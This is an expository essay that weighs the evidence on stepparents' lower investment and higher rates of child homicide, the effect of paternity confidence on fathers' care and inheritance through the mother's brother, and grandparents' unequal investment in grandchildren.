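Hamilton's rule does not predict that stepparents will help unrelated children, yet most do. Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates*, explain this help as mating effort, meaning effort to win or keep a partner. A widow with a small child can agree to remarry only if the man helps with the child, and a man who accepts may later have children with her. Similarly, male bluebirds that replace a dead or absent father sometimes feed his nestlings, though less than a father would. Daly and Perry therefore expect human stepparents to invest in their stepchildren, but less than genetic parents do.

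Daly and Perry regard killings of stepchildren as a by-product of weaker parental feeling, which leaves an angry adult with less restraint, and not as behaviour that selection favoured. When a male langur monkey takes over a troop, he often kills the nursing infants, and their mothers then become fertile again sooner. Human stepparents, by contrast, rarely kill, and in traditional societies a man who did so risked revenge from the child's relatives. Many of the children killed had also suffered weeks or months of earlier assaults, which make a child harder to raise.

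A large difference in how often stepparents and genetic parents kill children need not mean a large difference in their average hostility. Suppose that hostility to children follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that only people at least four standard deviations above the average for genetic parents kill. If the average stepparent were one standard deviation more hostile, stepparents would kill about 43 times as often, although the two groups' levels of hostility would overlap a great deal.

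### Deaths per child at risk in Canada and Britain

Between 1974 and 1990, Canadian genetic fathers beat 74 children under five to death, and stepfathers beat 55 to death. Daly and Wilson (2001) compared the risks in *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination against stepchildren* by dividing the deaths by child-years, where one child-year is one child living with a father for one year. Genetic fathers accounted for 28.3 million child-years and stepfathers for about 0.17 million. The rate was 2.6 deaths per million child-years for genetic fathers and 321.6 for stepfathers, more than 120 times as high.

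Splitting the same data by marital status shows that this ratio combines the effect of being a stepfather with the effect of being unmarried.

| Man living with the child's mother | Children under five, yearly average | Beaten to death, 1974–1990 | Deaths per million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic father, married | 1,615,000 | 48 | 1.8 |
| Genetic father, unmarried | 50,000 | 26 | 30.6 |
| Stepfather, married | 5,000 | 6 | 70.6 |
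| Stepfather, unmarried | 5,000 | 49 | 576.5 |

Among married men, stepfathers killed at about 40 times the rate of genetic fathers, and among unmarried men at about 19 times. Both ratios are far below the overall 120 because unmarried men killed more often, whether stepfathers or genetic fathers, and stepfathers were much more likely to be unmarried. The ratio for married men is uncertain, because only six married stepfathers killed, and the estimate that 5,000 children lived with such men comes from sample surveys that must have included few of these families.

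In England and Wales between 1977 and 1990, genetic fathers beat 117 children under five to death, and stepfathers beat 103. The ratio of the risk from stepfathers to the risk from genetic fathers is 103/117 times the number of children with genetic fathers for each child with a stepfather, so it depends heavily on how many young children had stepfathers.

| Assumed share of under-fives | With genetic father | With stepfather | Ratio of risks |
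|---|---|---|---|
| A household survey of 1985 | 84% | 5% | 15 |
| Later British surveys | 98.2% | 1.8% | 49 |
| Daly and Wilson's limits | 90% | 1% | 79 |
| Half as many stepfathers | 90% | 0.5% | 158 |

The 1985 survey probably counted some genetic fathers as stepfathers because they had married the mother after the birth. In *The "Cinderella effect"*, Daly and Wilson estimate that fewer than 1 percent of children lived with stepfathers and that the ratio was well over 100. If 90 percent of children lived with genetic fathers, a ratio above 100 requires that less than about 0.8 percent lived with stepfathers. That is possible, but they did not demonstrate it.

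The comparison children must also match the victims in age. Almost no child has a stepfather at birth, and the share who do then rises by about one percentage point a year. Since most victims are very young, comparing them with all children under five overstates how common stepfathers were at the victims' ages, and so understates the risk.

### The United States

In *Methods of Filicide*, Weekes-Shackelford and Shackelford (2004) used FBI reports from 1976 to 1994 to compare killings by stepparents and genetic parents. Each year, stepfathers killed 60.0 of every million stepchildren under five, and genetic fathers killed 7.0 per million of their own. For fatal beatings alone, the rates were 55.9 and 5.6 per million. Stepmothers also killed at a higher rate than genetic mothers, 20.6 against 8.6 per million, but the stepmother rate is based on only 30 killings.

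Daly and Wilson think the tenfold ratio is much too low. The FBI told its coders to count only married men as stepfathers and to record a mother's live-in boyfriend as unrelated, but it counted genetic fathers whether or not they had married. The Canadian data suggest that excluding unmarried stepfathers matters, because unmarried men committed 49 of the 55 killings by stepfathers there. The American rate of 55.9 is also fairly close to the 70.6 for married stepfathers in Canada. These figures give good reason to think the American data miss many killings by live-in boyfriends, but they don't show that a complete count would give the ratio of 100 that Daly and Wilson expect.

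### The British reassessment

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson (2019), in *Child homicides by stepfathers*, repeated the British study with police records for 2000 to 2015. From three large surveys, they estimated that 1.77 percent of under-fives in two-parent families had stepfathers. Genetic fathers had killed 176 children under five and stepfathers 50. Genetic fathers had therefore committed 3.52 times as many killings, but 55.5 times as many children lived with a genetic father as with a stepfather, so the rate of killing per child was about 16 times as high for stepfathers.

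They thought even this ratio was too high because the two sources defined stepfathers differently. The police form had no suitable category for a mother's recent boyfriend, so an officer would probably call him a stepfather even if he lived elsewhere and hardly knew the child. The surveys counted only men in the household. In one of them, about 2.3 percent of mothers of children aged 33 months had a partner who lived elsewhere. If most of those men were not the child's father, including them would roughly double the number of "stepfathers" and halve the ratio.

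When Nobes and colleagues counted only killers who lived with the child, the ratio for under-fives fell to 11. They then adjusted for the father's age, because stepfathers tend to be younger than genetic fathers and young fathers are more likely to kill.

| Killings by fathers, England and Wales, 2000–2015 | Child under 5 | Child aged 5–17 |
|---|---|---|
| All men whom police recorded as fathers or stepfathers | 16 | 1.9 |
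| Only men living with the child | 11 | 1.0 |
| The same men, adjusted for father's age | 5.8 | 1.0 |

The adjusted ratio of 5.8 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 11.8. It is based on 66 killings, only 11 of them by stepfathers, because the records gave living arrangements for only about half of the men. The adjustment divided men into just two age groups, above and below 24, so it may not remove the whole effect of age. Some of the 11 stepfathers may have been boyfriends who had recently moved in.

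Nobes and colleagues argued that the lack of excess risk above age four counts against an evolutionary explanation, since relatedness does not change with age. But this result rests on 27 killings, three by stepfathers, and its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 3.6. The killings also differed in kind from those of younger children. Fathers beat only one child over four to death, while genetic fathers killed 18 older children by arson and 19 with sharp instruments. Many such killings may be family murder-suicides, in which, according to Daly and Wilson, stepfathers are much less overrepresented than in beatings. In an earlier Canadian study of serious abuse, most of it not fatal, the excess risk to stepchildren shrank with age but did not disappear. Their risk was 40 times that of other children under five, 19 times at ages five to ten and 10 times at ages 11 to 17.

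Daly and Wilson suggested that stepfathers of very young children face the most pressure to behave like real fathers, and resent it. This would explain the decline, but they proposed it after seeing the pattern, and nobody has tested it directly.

### Daly's commentary and the reply

In *"Cinderella Effects" in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large*, Daly (2022) called the new British figures useful but accused Nobes and colleagues of misrepresenting earlier work. He said that many studies in several countries had found ratios of 100 or more for fatal batterings of babies. In *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the "Cinderella effect"*, Nobes (2023) replied that Daly had largely accepted the lower British ratios without admitting what they implied. He also argued that confounding factors such as the father's age probably explain most or all of the excess risk.

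Some of the disagreement arises because Daly's figure is for beatings, while the ratio of 16 covers every method of killing. In the later British data, 39 percent of killings by stepfathers were beatings, against 18 percent of those by genetic fathers, so the ratio for beatings was above 30. If shaking counts as beating, the shares become 56 and 41 percent, and the ratio falls to about 21. Nobes and colleagues also noted that killings of young children by stepfathers fell by 62 percent between the two British studies, while those by genetic fathers fell by only 29 percent. They allowed that the ratio for beatings in the earlier period might have approached Daly and Wilson's figure.

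The objection about boyfriends who lived elsewhere is weaker for Canada. Daly and Wilson wrote in 2001 that their published estimates excluded such men, and *Responses to Daly's (2022) Criticisms of Nobes et al. (2019)* (Nobes, 2023) discusses this point under the heading of errors in the 2019 article. Youth remains a fair objection to the Canadian ratio, because Daly and Wilson tested the mother's age, which explained 13 percent of the excess risk in one study, but not the father's.

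### The Swedish dispute

In 2000, Hans Temrin and colleagues reported that Swedish stepchildren were at no greater risk of being killed than children living with two genetic parents. Daly and Wilson objected that the study had compared victims, most of them very young, with all Swedish children up to 15, who were much more likely to have acquired a stepparent. Using population figures that Temrin supplied for children aged one to four, they found that stepparents made up only 0.89 percent of parent-child pairs living together. Genetic parents had killed 53 children in this age group, a rate of 3.8 per million pairs a year, and stepparents had killed four, a rate of 31.7 per million.

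Daly and Wilson's correction is right, because the victims and the comparison group must be of similar ages. But the ratio of 8.4 is based on only four deaths, when about half a death would be expected if the rates were equal. An excess that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Daly and Wilson speculated that Sweden's welfare state relieves stepparents of obligations they would otherwise resent.

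### Reporting, poverty and violent men

The philosopher David Buller proposed in 2005 that officials notice abuse by stepfathers and overlook the same abuse by genetic fathers. Daly and Wilson calculated in *Reply to David Buller* that Canadian genetic fathers would have needed to commit more than 500 undetected killings of under-fives every year to have killed as often as stepfathers. But fewer than 400 Canadian children of that age died each year from all causes other than disease and congenital abnormalities.

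A smaller bias is possible. A Colorado panel that reviewed child deaths found that officials had originally recorded 43 percent of the maltreatment deaths the panel attributed to parents, and 86 percent of those it attributed to unrelated people, including boyfriends. Officials recorded deaths caused by other relatives, including stepparents, about as often as those caused by parents. Many of the missed cases were deaths from neglect, such as drownings, for which reviewers tend to hold the parents responsible. Even if the whole twofold difference applied to stepfathers, correcting for it would lower a ratio from 120 to 60, or from 6 to 3.

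Surveys of children don't rely on officials' judgements. In a survey at two primary schools in Seoul, 40 percent of the children living with a stepparent reported severe beatings, compared with 7 percent of those living with both genetic parents. Children may exaggerate a stepparent's violence or conceal a genetic parent's, but both biases would have to be large to explain this difference.

Poverty is a risk factor for abuse, but Daly and Wilson found stepfamilies about as common in rich Canadian districts as in poor ones, so poverty could not explain much of the excess abuse in stepfamilies there. It is harder to rule out that violent or troubled people are more likely to form stepfamilies. In another Canadian study, stepfathers who had killed children had worse criminal records than genetic fathers who had done so. A mother with mental health problems might also be more likely both to separate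 from her child's father and to choose a violent partner. Nobes, Panagiotaki and colleagues (2018), in *Child Abuse By Stepparents*, reanalysed data on physical abuse in Colombia and attributed stepfathers' higher rate of violence to confounding factors such as their age.

If violent character fully explained the excess abuse in stepfamilies, violent men should attack their own children as well. Daly and Wilson collected three studies of abusive homes that contained both stepchildren and children of the couple. In all 10 homes in the first study, 9 of 10 in the second and 19 of 22 in the third, only the stepchildren were abused. The stepchildren were usually the eldest, whereas in ordinary families the youngest are slightly more likely to be victims. So the relationship to the child affects whom a violent person attacks. But the samples are small, and the choice of victim does not show how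 much of the excess comes from stepfamilies having more violent people. The two causes may also multiply each other's effects, if abuse requires both a violent man and a child he feels little for.

### Everyday care

Studies of ordinary care are more direct evidence about the average stepparent than killings are. American stepparents spend less on stepchildren's food, medical and dental care and higher education than genetic parents with similar means spend on their children. Daly and Perry describe research by the economist Anne Case and colleagues, who found that children with stepmothers did worse on food and medical checkups, while children with stepfathers did worse on large expenses such as tuition. Women tend to control food and checkups and men tend to control large expenses, which suggests that the stepparent's own choices matter. But a stepchild often has another parent living elsewhere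 who may pay some of the bills, which a household survey could miss.

In a Trinidadian village, Mark Flinn (1988) observed that stepfathers spent less time with children than genetic fathers did and that more of their interactions were hostile. The differences shrank when the mother was present, as one would expect if men care for stepchildren partly to please her. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, Frank Marlowe (1999) saw stepfathers mind their stepchildren in camp but never play with them. Stepchildren and genetic children also differ in what they receive in wills and in the care their grandparents give them.

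Stepparents' feelings also differ from those of genetic parents. In interviews with well-established middle-class American stepfamilies, only 53 percent of stepfathers and 25 percent of stepmothers said they had any parental feeling for their stepchildren. But most stepparents and stepchildren judge their relationship at least somewhat positively, and stepchildren only occasionally do worse than children of single parents. Stepparents generally give something of value, as the mating-effort account predicts.

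### Relatedness or early contact

Genetic fathers, unlike most stepfathers, usually know a child from birth. Nobes and colleagues proposed that children are in most danger during the first year of their relationship with a father, before he has formed a bond with them. In their data, genetic fathers killed 111 children in the first year of life and 22 in the second, while stepfathers killed 11 and then 21. On this account, genetic fathers had passed their dangerous period by the second year, but many stepfathers had just arrived. The proposal could also explain why violent stepfathers tend to spare their own children, whom they have known since birth. Nobes and colleagues could not test it because the police records do not show how long each man had known the child.

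Their figures allow a rough comparison for a baby's first year, when every father, genetic or step, has known the child for less than twelve months. About 1.5 percent of one-year-olds in two-parent homes had a stepfather, and the share among babies must have been lower. Even at 1.5 percent, the 11 killings by stepfathers and 111 by genetic fathers would mean that stepfathers killed babies at about 6.5 times the rate of genetic fathers. Short acquaintance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole excess, although these figures include boyfriends who lived elsewhere and don't account for the men's ages.

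Daly and Perry know of only one systematic comparison between stepfathers who were present from birth and those who came later, Flinn's study in Trinidad. Men who had moved in with women already pregnant by someone else were more hostile to the children than other stepfathers were. If early contact alone produced fatherly feeling, they should have been less hostile. But there were only a few such men. Other studies find that relationships with stepchildren are better the longer they have lasted, partly because the worst ones end early.

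Stepfathers also know that the child is not theirs. Daly and Perry describe a New Zealander who moved in with a pregnant woman, cared for the baby while she worked, and killed him when he was five months old. The man told police, "He's just not mine." The judge thought he had come to resent the baby because its looks reminded him of the biological father. One killer's explanation is weak evidence about stepfathers in general, and it is unclear whether he minded the missing genetic tie or the reminder of another man.

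Adoptive parents also know that they are not genetically related to the child. British police recorded two killings by adoptive fathers between 2000 and 2015, against 69 by stepfathers, but comparing the risks would require the number of adopted children. Adoptive parents have usually chosen to raise the child, whereas a stepfather may have accepted the child in order to live with its mother. Unrelatedness may therefore do little harm unless the adult also feels burdened by somebody else's child.

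A stepfather is probably several times as likely as a genetic father of similar age to kill a young child who lives with him. The ratios above 100 are for fatal beatings in particular places and periods, and differences in the men's age, living arrangements and probably character explain much of them. Stepparents also give less everyday care on average, so care tracks relatedness to some extent even among adults in the same household role. Early contact with the child probably contributes to the difference, but the evidence suggests that a man's belief about whether the child is his also matters.

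## Paternity confidence, fathers' care and inheritance through the mother's brother

A husband usually cannot be certain that he fathered his wife's children. Kin selection predicts that his care for them will vary with how likely he thinks it is that they are his, and that if the odds are low enough, he will help his sister's children instead. In some societies, men leave their property and titles to their sisters' sons, and some anthropologists have attributed this custom to doubtful paternity.

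### When a sister's child is the closer relative

If each child of a married woman is her husband's with probability *p*, and a different outsider fathered each of the others, then a man's expected relatedness to his wife's child is *p*/2.

He and his sister certainly have the same mother, which contributes ¼ to their relatedness. They have the same father only if their mother's husband fathered both of them. This has probability *p*² and contributes *p*²/4. The man's relatedness to his sister's child is half the total, or 1/8 + *p*²/8. The sister's child is the closer relative when

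1/8 + *p*²/8 > *p*/2, or *p*² − 4*p* + 1 > 0,

which holds when *p* is below 2 − √3, about 0.268. Holden, Sear and Mace (2003), in *Matriliny as daughter-biased investment*, credit the threshold to a 1979 article by Greene.

| Chance that the husband is the father (*p*) | Relatedness to wife's child | Relatedness to sister's child | Benefit the sister's child needs, relative to the wife's child |
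|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.0 times |
| 0.98 | 0.490 | 0.245 | 2.0 times |
| 0.70 | 0.350 | 0.186 | 1.9 times |
| 0.52 | 0.260 | 0.159 | 1.6 times |
| 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.134 | equal |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.4 times |

The threshold depends on several assumptions. If a woman's outside children all have the same father, brothers and sisters are more closely related than the formula assumes, and the threshold rises to about 0.38. *Communal breeding promotes a matrilineal social system*, a study of the Mosuo of southwest China, mentions this objection. The formula also assumes the same *p* in both generations. A man whose own mother was faithful is related to his sister's child by 0.25, so for him the threshold is 0.5. The formula further assumes that the husband cannot tell which of his wife's children are his. If he can, he should favour his own children first, then his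 sister's, then his wife's other children.

### How often husbands are the fathers

In most populations that researchers have tested, *p* is far above any of these thresholds. *How Well Does Paternity Confidence Match Actual Paternity?* (Anderson 2006) compared published nonpaternity rates from many countries by how confident the men were. Among men with high confidence, the median rate was below 2 percent, according to the summary in *Blue Eyes Help Men Reduce the Cost of Cuckoldry*. Among men with low confidence, it was about 30 percent. The second figure comes largely from men who doubted enough to seek a test, so it is a poor guide to husbands in general. Even so, the typical doubter had about a 70 percent chance of being the father. Nonpaternity was no more common among men who were sure that a child was not theirs than among men who merely had doubts.

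Tests on living families might understate the rate of extra-pair paternity in the past, before reliable contraception. To estimate past rates, the Belgian geneticist Maarten Larmuseau and his colleagues tested pairs of men whose family trees showed a common ancestor in the male line. Such men should have matching Y chromosomes unless an outsider fathered a son somewhere along either line. In Belgium, the mismatches implied a rate of about 1 percent per generation over several centuries. The method misses cases in which the outsider was the husband's own brother or cousin, but these are probably too rare to matter here. UNSW's *The deep evolutionary links between monogamy and fatherhood* (2020) reports similar rates, between 1 and 3 percent, for historical South Africa and for the Dogon of Mali.

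The Himba, cattle herders in northwestern Namibia, are the main exception. *High rate of extrapair paternity in a human population* (2020), a study led by the anthropologist Brooke Scelza, found that men other than the husband had fathered 48 percent of the children, and that 70 percent of couples had at least one such child. Himba men and women commonly have lovers as well as spouses, with little stigma. *The Role of Spousal Separation on Norms Related to Gender and Sexuality* (2021) links this partly to the long periods couples spend apart, which make it hard for a man to guard his wife.

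In an earlier study, Himba women's reports put the rate at only 17 percent. The samples differed, but the gap is a reason to distrust low estimates from other societies that rest on interviews alone. Even at 48 percent, however, *p* is 0.52, nearly twice the threshold, so interview estimates would have to be off by even more for the simple theory to hold.

For some children, however, the threshold does matter. *Why men invest in non-biological offspring* (Prall and Scelza, 2020) reports that Himba men judged paternity correctly 73 percent of the time. If mistakes in both directions were equally common, then of 100 children born to married women, the husbands would claim about 51, of whom 38 were theirs, and deny about 49, of whom 14 were theirs. A husband's expected relatedness to a child he denies would be about 0.14, slightly less than the 0.16 to his sister's child. UNSW reports that most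 of the mistakes were men claiming children who were not theirs, so the true figure for denied children is probably lower.

### Doubtful paternity and matrilineal societies

Thirty-one of the 186 societies in a standard cross-cultural sample (17 percent) are matrilineal, meaning that people trace descent group membership through women. In many of them a man's heir is his sister's son. Relatedness alone would lead one to expect the heir to be his own son, but Richard Alexander proposed in 1974 that paternity was so doubtful in these societies that the nephew was the closer relative.

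Gaulin and Schlegel (1980), Hartung (1981, 1985) and Flinn found that matrilineal societies tend to have low paternity confidence. Flinn used reports of adultery and divorce from 288 societies. But these studies relied on ethnographers' descriptions, and nobody has compared genetically measured rates of nonpaternity in matrilineal and other societies. Holden and colleagues also think matriliny partly causes low confidence. A woman supported by her brothers has less to lose if her husband leaves, and a man whose herd will go to his nephews has less reason to watch his wife. The correlation would then exist even if doubt about paternity had never changed how people inherit.

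Hartung tried to close the gap between the threshold and plausible rates by considering later generations. A man's link to descendants in the male line weakens with every generation because each birth brings a new chance of an outside father, while the link through his sister's daughters does not weaken in this way. After *n* generations, he is more closely related to the female line whenever *p*ⁿ < (1 + *p*²)/4. The threshold is 0.725 for a great-grandson (*n* = 3), and it rises with each further generation. At *p* = 0.98, the female line would become the closer one after 36 generations.

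Holden and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why a tendency to favour sons would fail to spread. Selection acts in each generation, and a man who gives his cattle to his own sons has more grandchildren. Hartung's calculations therefore show where a man's genes would end up, but not that the custom could survive competition from one that favours sons.

### Wealth for daughters' children

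Holden and colleagues propose that matriliny begins with the grandparents. A woman is related by ¼ to her daughter's child but only by *p*/4 to her son's. If a unit of wealth gives a son *B*ₛ extra children and a daughter *B*ᴅ, she should favour her daughter when

*B*ₛ/*B*ᴅ < 1/*p*.

Moderate doubt about paternity is enough to favour inheritance through the mother's brother. If wealth helps sons and daughters equally, any doubt favours giving it to daughters. When a man's wealth passes to his sister's son, the man's mother has in effect lent it to her son for life and then passed it to her daughter's child.

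The model also predicts which kinds of property should go to daughters. Livestock help sons more, because men in many African societies pay for wives in cattle and need to defend herds from raiders. In a sample of 565 societies, 47 of the 188 that farmed without ploughs or large livestock were matrilineal, compared with 19 of the 242 that herded animals or combined herding with farming. Mace and Holden also found that African societies with cattle were less likely to be matrilineal, after allowing for common ancestry.

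They tested the model on two peoples. Among the Gabbra, patrilineal camel herders in northern Kenya, the number of children rose 2.98 times as steeply with wealth for men as for women. Daughters would therefore be the better heirs only if *p* were below 1/2.98, or 0.34 (the article prints 0.36, apparently an error). Among the matrilineal Chewa of Malawi, where about three-quarters of land passes from mother to daughter, the rise was 1.07 times as steep for men as for women, so daughters would be the better heirs if *p* were below 0.94.

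The contrast is in the predicted direction, but the Chewa result is weaker evidence than it appears. Wealth was measured as the size of the household's garden, and a husband and wife who stay married share both the garden and the children, so similar slopes for the two sexes are nearly guaranteed. Larger families may also have cleared larger gardens, since Holden and colleagues report that labour, rather than land, limited harvests. Nobody had measured paternity among the Chewa, so it is unknown whether *p* was below 0.94.

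Holden and colleagues argue that men tolerate matrilineal inheritance because grandfathers, too, are surer of their daughters' children. That could explain why a father gives land to his daughter, but not why a man's herd goes to his nephew, since under that rule the man inherited the herd from his mother's brother and his father never owned it. Women may have enforced the arrangement. Live Science, reporting on a 2012 paper in which Alan Rogers reopened the question, notes that women have a say in inheritance, and that a man who neglects either his sister's or his wife's children may face complaints from that side of the family.

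Fortunato (2012), in *The evolution of matrilineal kinship organization*, uses game theory, in which one man's best choice depends on what others do, to model inheritance through the mother's brother. Where a woman has several husbands, each doubts his paternity and may gain more inclusive fitness by investing in his sister's children. The wife then gains nothing from having several husbands, because they all support their own sisters. More generally, if a man's brothers-in-law already provide for his children, his own help adds less, and a nephew without another provider may benefit from it more than twice as much as his children would.

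### Brothers who stay at home

Among the Mosuo, brothers and sisters live together in their mother's house all their lives, and a man visits his wife at night. He has a duty to look after his sisters' children but not his own. Some ethnographers have described the Mosuo as highly promiscuous, so they were an obvious candidate for the paternity explanation. But nobody had genetic data on them when *Communal breeding promotes a matrilineal social system* appeared in 2013.

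That study explains the men's behaviour by how households share food. If three sisters raise their children from one farm, a husband who works there feeds the children of all three, but only his wife's are related to him. Suppose each sister has the same number of children and each child gets an equal share. If paternity is certain, the husband's average relatedness to the children on his wife's farm is 0.5/3, or 0.17, compared with 0.25 on his own sisters' farm. With two sisters on each farm, the averages are equal, and any doubt about paternity makes his average relatedness higher on his own sisters' farm.

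On this account, paternity doubt plays a minor part and the custom fits kin selection fairly well. A 2022 follow-up, *Communal breeding by women is associated with lower investment from husbands*, found that husbands invested less where women raised children together. But women may also pool their work because their husbands contribute little, and the model assumes the shared households that need explaining.

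### Fathers who doubt

Comparing fathers within one population avoids many of the differences between societies, but in most Western populations too few men doubt their paternity for a good comparison. Kermyt Anderson, Hillard Kaplan and Jane Lancaster asked men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, about their partners' pregnancies, and the men reported low paternity confidence for only 49 of 3,066 pregnancies. They refused to answer for about another 3 percent, and some of those men may also have had doubts. Men with low confidence said they spent less time with the child in group settings and were less involved in its schooling, and those pregnancies more often preceded a divorce. An unhappy marriage could produce all three results, since it gives a man reason both to suspect his wife and to stay away from home. Many other studies use father–child resemblance as a stand-in for paternity confidence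 instead of asking men about it.

The Himba offer a much better test because doubt about paternity is common and people talk about it openly. They call a child whose father is not the mother's husband *omoka*, and the husband is still the child's social father. *The ethics and logistics of field-based genetic paternity studies* (Scelza, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which families marry girls off before puberty. About a third of these brides never go to live with the husband. If such a woman has children before she marries again, the husband has obligations to them, though he can be certain that they are not his.

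Prall and Scelza first presented 16 Himba men with stories in which a father gave an *omoka* child less than his other children. There was strong agreement among the men that this was wrong, whether the father gave the child less meat or livestock, paid less for a son's bride, or gave the child a lesser place in the home. The men also said that such treatment was fairly common, and that a father who did it could be scolded, lose his good name, or even be divorced or lose the child to its mother's family.

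Fathers' treatment of *omoka* children depended on the kind of care. *Omoka* children received as much livestock as others, and fathers paid as much for *omoka* sons' brides as for others'. But *omoka* girls were lighter than other girls, with about a 97 percent probability that the difference was in that direction, and *omoka* boys were more likely to go to live with foster parents. Prall and Scelza point out that neighbours can see a gift of cattle but not how much a girl eats or works at home. They also suggest that fathers keep *omoka* girls at home because girls work hard and bring in a bride payment. These explanations are plausible, but Prall and Scelza offered them after seeing how each sex fared, and adding paternity hardly improved the prediction of children's growth.

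The men's reasons were mostly social. One said that women like a generous man and that other men listen to him. Another looked forward to his wives' children, including those by their boyfriends, wearing the necklace that marks a father's death. A generous man can therefore gain wives, allies and a reputation by caring for children who carry none of his genes, much as a stepfather gains a partner. Husbands also benefit from one another's tolerance. If other Himba men father nearly half of the children born to wives, the average man has about as many children in other households as there are other men's children in his own. The norm of tolerance protects all of these children.

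In *Paternity confidence and social obligations explain men's allocations to romantic partners*, Scelza, Prall and Starkweather (2020) found that Himba men still favoured partners they thought faithful in an experimental giving game, though obligations to a wife weakened this preference. In the simulations in *Paternal provisioning results from ecological change* (Alger, Hooper and colleagues, 2020), men who provision children could emerge despite very uncertain paternity if their contributions added enough to other people's. Among the Bari and Ache of South America, who believe that several men can father one child, children with more than one named father are more likely to survive.

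The Himba evidence is strong against the idea that men everywhere withhold care in proportion to their doubts about paternity. It is weaker evidence that norms can override relatedness when a great deal is at stake, because Himba fathers give their children little. Gifts of livestock are small, and bridewealth is only one or two cows and a few smaller animals. Most of a man's wealth is in cattle, which go to his relatives on his mother's side, and his wife's affairs don't affect how closely he is related to them. No one measured affection either, so a husband who gives equal gifts may still feel closer to the children he believes are his.

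Most Himba men now say they would prefer cattle to pass from father to son. If that happens while nearly half of children are fathered by someone other than their mother's husband, a man who treats all his wife's children equally will give far more to other men's children than he does today, and the norm of equal treatment will be much harder to maintain.

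## Grandparents' unequal investment

If a man may not be the father of his wife's child, his parents may not be the child's grandparents. His father's link to the child is even less certain, because he may not be the man's father either. Kin selection therefore predicts that the four grandparents will not invest equally in the child, although each is nominally related to it by 0.25. Researchers have found such differences in many countries, but uncertain paternity probably explains only a small part of them.

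### The usual ordering

In 1996 the German psychologists Harald Euler and Barbara Weitzel reported on 1,857 adults who had rated how much each grandparent cared for them in childhood. Among the 603 who gave complete ratings, the mother's mother was rated highest, followed by the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. The ordering did not depend on the grandparents' ages, how far away they lived or whether other grandparents were available.

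Adults may misremember their childhoods, so reports from children are a useful check. *Matrilateral bias of grandparental investment in grandchildren persists* (Helle, Tanskanen and colleagues, 2022) used a 2007 survey of 1,430 schoolchildren aged 11 to 16 in England and Wales. The percentages below are calculated from its data and leave out missing answers, most of which concern grandparents who had died.

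| Child's report | Mother's mother | Mother's father | Father's mother | Father's father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees them at least twice a week | 57 | 52 | 43 | 40 |
| They look after the child about weekly or more | 30 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| Can depend on them "a lot" | 53 | 47 | 40 | 36 |
| They usually give money or other help | 55 | 52 | 48 | 45 |

The ordering is the same on every measure, but many fathers' fathers do more than many mothers' mothers. The percentages also don't account for age or distance.

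Studies that compare different grandparents may be comparing different kinds of people. Busch, Olaisen and colleagues (2018), in *Do mothers also "manipulate" grandparental care?*, avoided this problem by questioning 87 Norwegian grandparents who each had grandchildren through both a son and a daughter. Forty-five percent saw their daughter's first child daily or weekly, and 29 percent saw their son's first child that often. With so few people, chance could still account for the difference (*p* = 0.08).

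The ordering does not hold for every kind of help. *The role of mating effort and co-residence history in step-grandparental investment* (Pettay, Coall and colleagues, 2024) found that German maternal grandmothers did more childcare than any other grandparents, but paternal grandparents were about as likely as maternal grandmothers to give the grandchildren money or substantial gifts.

### Counting uncertain links

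The paternity explanation is based on the number of uncertain father-child links between grandparent and grandchild. The mother's mother has none, because she knows that she gave birth to her daughter and that her daughter gave birth to the child. The mother's father has one, because he may not be his daughter's father. The father's mother also has one, because her son may not be the child's father. The father's father has two, because he may not be his son's father and his son may not be the child's father.

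If each supposed father is the real one with probability *p*, a grandparent with *k* uncertain links has an expected relatedness of 0.25 × *p*ᵏ.

| Chance that each father is the real one (*p*) | No uncertain link | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| 0.77 | 0.250 | 0.193 | 0.148 |

In genetic tests, the probability of paternity, *p*, is about 0.99 in most populations, which makes the father's father only 2 percent less closely related to the child, on average, than the mother's mother. Yet in the English and Welsh survey he was only 60 percent as likely as she was to look after the child weekly. If care were proportional to relatedness, *p* would have to be about 0.77 to produce that gap, and about 0.90 to produce the smaller gap in money. Some researchers in the 1980s and 1990s used similar reasoning to estimate nonpaternity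 from adults' ratings of their grandparents, and got rates of 10 to 20 percent, far above the roughly 1 percent found in genetic tests.

However, care need not be proportional to relatedness. If returns to care barely diminish, a small difference in relatedness can lead to a much larger difference in care. Suppose a grandmother has 100 hours to divide between her daughter's child and her son's child, with the same needs, and *p* is 0.99. If the benefit grows as the square root of the hours, she should give 50.5 hours to her daughter's child and 49.5 to her son's. Even if it grows as the hours to the power 0.75, the split is only 51 to 49. A 60 to 40 split requires a power of about 0.975, which is hard to believe for babysitting because it means an hour does almost as much good for a child who has already had fifty as for one who has had none.

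Defenders can reply that people inherited feelings suited to higher ancestral rates of nonpaternity. Busch and colleagues cite surveys in which men guessed that about 10 percent of children have a biological father other than the supposed one, and women guessed as high as 14 percent. They also think the true rate in Western countries was 8 to 10 percent in the 1930s, which is hard to reconcile with Belgian family trees that imply about 1 percent for centuries. Nobody knows the rate among early humans. At 10 percent, the father's father would be, on average, 19 percent less closely related to a grandchild than the mother's mother. That difference is enough to matter, but it is much smaller than the gap in childcare.

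The link count also predicts that the mother's father and the father's mother will invest equally, but the mother's father usually invests more. A more basic problem is that every uncertain link is between a man and his child. The number of women in each chain, including the grandparent, is 2 for the mother's mother, 1 for the mother's father and the father's mother, and 0 for the father's father. Any theory in which women hold families together therefore predicts the same ordering as the paternity theory, and researchers need evidence other than the ordering to tell them apart.

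### Help through the mother

Sociologists have long described women as kin-keepers, who remember birthdays, arrange visits and ask relatives for help. A mother usually does most of the daily childcare, and if she is close to her own mother, she will probably ask her for help before asking her mother-in-law. On this account, the mother's mother does more because she is asked more often, and the father's parents see the child in whatever time is left.

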